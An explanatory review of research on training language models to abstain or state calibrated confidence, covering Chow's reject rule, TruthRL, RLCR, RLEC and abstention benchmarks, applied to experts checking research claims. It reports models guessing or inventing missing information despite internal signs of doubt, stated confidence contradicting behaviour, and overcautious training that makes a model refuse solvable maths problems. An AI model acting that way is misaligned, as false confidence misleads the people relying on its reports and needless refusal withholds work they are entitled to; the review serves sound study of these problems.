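For research claims, *t* can be the expert's break-even precision, *c*/*V*. An expert who checks a claim gains *V* − *c* if it is right and loses *c* if it is wrong. With *t* set to *c*/*V*, the penalty for a wrong answer, *t*/(1 − *t*), equals the expert's loss divided by the gain, *c*/(*V* − *c*). In the running example, a check costs $1,000 and a right claim is worth $20,000, so *t* is 5 percent and the penalty is only about 0.05 points. The expert who sometimes accepts wrong claims had a break-even precision of 15 percent, which gives a penalty of about 0.18 points.

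Some human exams, including several US and Indian entrance tests, have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to tell the model the penalty. Different users need different confidence thresholds, and a model that isn't told the threshold can't suit all of them.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how stating a penalty for wrong answers changes developers' incentives. They gave four models from late 2025 a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30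 points per question.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers were right. Telling the models the scoring rule, which made answering worthwhile only above that level, was not enough to make them follow it.

### Chow's rule and the error-coverage curve

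The rule is much older than language models. A machine that reads letters can guess at an unclear one or reject it and pass it to a person. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the policy that rejects the fewest items at a given error rate, which is to reject any item whose most likely label has a probability below a fixed threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* has the machine abstain when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention 0.25, the machine should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 25 percent, which is the same as a *t* of 75 percent.

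Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate, without checking the claims. Suppose that raising the confidence threshold from 80 to 90 percent withdraws ten more claims. Each has a 10 to 20 percent chance of being wrong, so on average about 1.5 of the ten would be wrong.

All of this assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. An expert could similarly require higher confidence from a model in fields where it has been overconfident.

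An *error-coverage curve* plots the share of a model's answers that are wrong against the share of questions it answers. It shows how well the model can choose what to answer. Suppose a system writes 100 proofs, of which 30 are right, and its confidence is well calibrated. It gives 10 proofs a 90 percent chance of being right, 20 proofs a 60 percent chance, 30 a 20 percent chance and 40 a 7.5 percent chance.

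| Lowest confidence submitted | Proofs submitted | Right | Error rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 30 | 21 | 30% | 70% |
| 20% | 60 | 27 | 55% | 90% |
| 7.5% | 100 | 30 | 70% | 100% |

An expert with a break-even precision of 15 percent should receive 60 of these proofs, and 45 percent of them will be right. The average is three times the threshold because *t* is the minimum for each proof. An expert who confused the average with the minimum and set *t* to 45 percent would receive only 30 proofs and miss 6 right ones that were worth the effort of finding.

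The curve depends only on how well the model ranks its claims. Calibration determines whether the model stops at the right point on the curve. If the model labelled the 20 percent group "50 percent", the curve would not change, but an expert who asked for at least 40 percent confidence would receive 60 proofs instead of 30.

### Rewarding right answers, abstentions and errors differently

Much recent training of language models uses *reinforcement learning*. The model tries a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the program scores only correctness, the model learns to guess.

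Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts *t* at 50 percent. They also tried other rewards for abstaining, including −0.5, which lowers *t* to 25 percent, and 0.5, which raises it to 75 percent. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided. Some figures are calculated from the published ones.

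| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Threshold of 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| Threshold of 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| Threshold of 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Training on correctness alone produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. Training with the 50 percent threshold halved the number of wrong answers and lost fewer than four right answers per hundred questions. On especially hard questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with this threshold abstained 84.5 percent of the time.

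Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best. But they compare the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the score the neutral version was trained on. An expert with a break-even precision of 75 percent would weigh a wrong answer three times as heavily as a right one. By that measure, the version with the 75 percent threshold scores about 3 points per hundred questions and the neutral version about −2.

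These figures also allow a rough check of Chow's rule. The 75 percent version gave 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones than the 50 percent version, so about 63 percent of the extra answers it withheld would have been right. This falls between 50 and 75 percent, as the rule predicts. The step from 25 to 50 percent fits less well, because only 13 percent of the extra answers withheld would have been right. The 25 percent version apparently still answered many questions it should have declined.

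*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same kind of reward but varies the penalty with how serious errors are in a field. It suggests a penalty of 1 point for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the higher penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 99 percent. This approach requires a separately trained model for each penalty, which is awkward for research because break-even precision can differ from one claim to the next.

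Penalising errors can also stop a model from learning. If the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts receive the same score, so training has no basis for favouring one over another. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of this kind of collapse as a caveat to error-penalised scoring. It also argues that rewards for correctness must outweigh rewards for honest confidence.

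### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can instead answer every question and say how likely each answer is to be right. The expert then applies the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* now be the stated confidence. The reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

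The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. A right answer given with 80 percent confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while a wrong one scores −0.64. At 30 percent confidence, a right answer scores 0.51 and a wrong one −0.09.

If an answer's true chance of being right is *p*, stating a confidence of *p* gives the highest average reward, which is *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Without the reward for correctness, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Some other common scoring rules can still favor deliberately wrong answers even when correctness is rewarded. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence earns about −0.19 on average, while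 a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions that require combining two passages. They had removed some of the passages so that the model would often lack evidence. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The second row of the table gives averages for six other sets of questions, on facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

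| Questions | Untrained | Trained on correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| Other kinds | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |

Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1 percent with RLCR and 63.0 percent with ordinary training. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward.

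The model trained with RLCR was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones, but it ranked its answers about equally well on both. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it gave the right one higher confidence about 69 percent of the time on familiar kinds of question and 68 percent on unfamiliar ones. For a model trained on mathematics, the figure fell from 67 to 60 percent. Chance is 50 percent, so even 69 percent is far from reliable. In mathematics, a verifier, a separate model trained only to judge the answers, reached 78 percent, so it would have been the better filter.

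*CalibraRL* (2026) combines the two approaches for questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. The model may abstain, and if it answers, a Brier penalty deducts more points for confident errors than for hesitant ones. A wrong answer always loses at least 1 point, so the model can't avoid the penalty by lowering its confidence.

### One model for every threshold

Kalai and colleagues wanted a single model that would follow whatever threshold the user stated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an early attempt to train one, using their wording and a random threshold for each training question. The attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold.

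He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a likely reason in the standard training method, which subtracts the average score for a group of attempts from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a question produce three wrong answers and one abstention. Each wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 50 percent and −9 at 90 percent. After the division, the abstention counts for 1.73 and each wrong answer for −0.58 at both thresholds, so the model can't learn to respond to the larger penalty.

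Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Penalties near *t* = 100 percent then become large enough to disrupt training, so RLEC gradually shrinks the rewards for high thresholds. By the end of training, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and an abstention earns 0. Answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining in the same cases as before. If *t* is *c*/*V*, these rewards equal the expert's gains and losses from checking a claim, divided by *V*.

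With RLEC, a model with 4 billion parameters did abstain more often as He and colleagues raised the threshold. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19 percent of questions at a threshold of 10 percent and about 49 percent at a threshold of 90 percent. Its precision rose from about 68 to 81 percent, a useful gain but still short of the 90 percent requested.

The results varied greatly by subject. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, precision generally met or exceeded the stated threshold, and wrong answers declined much faster than right ones. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, a larger model's precision fell short of the threshold by an average of 37 percentage points, the same shortfall as for a model trained only on correctness. RLEC cut the larger model's losses by more than half by making it abstain more often, but the answers it still gave seem to have been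 hardly more reliable. A model may be able to detect a gap in its calculation more easily than a false memory.

He and colleagues also prove a link between RLEC and RLCR. Suppose a model states a confidence of *q*, and its answer goes to every expert whose threshold is below *q*. If the experts' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the model's average score under RLEC's final rewards is exactly half its RLCR reward. One honest probability can therefore serve experts with very different thresholds. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a more general result that allows some thresholds to count more than others. A developer whose users mostly have thresholds between 5 and 20 percent could use this to concentrate training on that range.

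On the larger model, the two methods had similar error-coverage curves. RLEC could abstain more often at high thresholds and responded to changes of a single percentage point, while the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of ten points. An expert with a break-even precision of 5 percent would need finer steps, because a stated confidence of 0 or 10 percent does not show whether a claim reaches 5 percent.

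### Reasoning training and the newest models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rested on a false premise, others lacked necessary information, and others had no known answer. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24 percent less on average than the versions without it, even though models that work through a problem at length before answering are much better at mathematics.

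The decline in abstention also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Kirichenko and colleagues removed essential information from ordinary test problems, and the reasoning models often made up what was missing. Some wrote doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on reasoning problems but generally made the models abstain even less. Larger models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones, although a carefully written instruction improved abstention.

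These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but at least one newer family shows the same pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on robot instructions they should decline, such as those that mention an object that isn't there. GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) covers more recent models and is closer to research. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 percent for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained on about 6 percent of questions and the Claude models on 36 to 49 percent.

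A model that knew the subject should abstain far more often when no option is right, but abstention rates rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). When every option was wrong, Astra still chose one about 26 percent of the time, and the ChatGPT 5.6 models did so about 90 percent of the time. The newest models therefore differ widely in caution, but much of it seems to have little to do with whether a right answer is available.

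### Caution in the wrong places

A model can learn to say "I don't know" too readily. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model on examples to say "I don't know" to questions it could not answer before. On school-level mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the untrained model answered 83 percent correctly. After R-Tuning, it answered 2 percent correctly and abstained on 91 percent. After TruthRL, it answered 85 percent correctly and abstained on only 3 percent.

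Experts would probably not notice if a research system withheld a correct proof of an open problem, because the abstention would look the same as if the model had nothing to offer. Developers could keep the withheld attempts, along with the model's confidence in each, so that someone with a lower break-even precision can look through them. They could also have experts check a sample, as with a verifier's rejections.

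A model trained to abstain on one kind of question may also answer too often on harder ones. On a set of questions that require several linked facts, the Llama version of TruthRL abstained about three-quarters of the time when it had no documents to consult. Only a third of its remaining answers were right, although its training favored answering only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent. Open problems are harder than almost any training question, so a research system may also answer them too often.

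A model's stated confidence can also conflict with its behavior. Damani and colleagues asked their model the same question repeatedly and added up its confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 100 percent, but on unfamiliar questions it often did. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. When asked directly whether a concept existed, they were wrong 16 percent of the time, but when asked what it meant, they invented a meaning 33 percent of the time. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have internal signals that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

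An expert should be wary of relying on a single statement of confidence. Asking a system to prove a conjecture and, separately, to disprove it would expose some contradictions. If the system reports 80 percent confidence in both proofs, at least one of those figures is far too high.

### From short questions to research claims

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short, known answers. Kalai and colleagues used only factual questions in their experiment, and Wei and colleagues used mostly factual ones. Damani and colleagues added mathematics and science, as did He and colleagues, but a program could still grade the answers. The questions about Arctic science were multiple-choice. No model in these studies had to decide whether to put forward a new proof, a bug report or an experimental finding. Some systems declined to answer First Proof problems, but nobody graded what they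 withheld.

The gap exists partly because training needs so many graded answers. He and colleagues used 30,000 questions, with several attempts at each. Paying experts $1,000 to grade each research proof would cost $30 million for that many questions, even with only one attempt at each. Lean can grade formal proofs cheaply, but it also rejects the wrong ones automatically, so experts have less need for a model that abstains. Honest statements of confidence would help most with prose proofs and laboratory hypotheses, where grading is slow and expensive. Developers will probably have to train on questions that are easy to grade and hope that the result carries over to those that aren't.

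Scoring research claims as right, wrong or abstained leaves out partial results. A model that can prove only a special case should say so and get partial credit. Its confidence that a proof is correct also doesn't indicate whether the proof is new.

Experts can correct some miscalibration by recording how often a system's claims turn out to be right. If it labels 20 proofs "80 percent" and 12 are correct, they can read its next "80 percent" as about 60. This correction is rough, because with only 20 proofs the true figure could be from 36 to 81 percent. It also can't help if the system ranks its claims badly. But Damani and colleagues' factual model ranked its answers almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, so a system's confidence may still help experts choose which claims to read first, even when the percentages are wrong.
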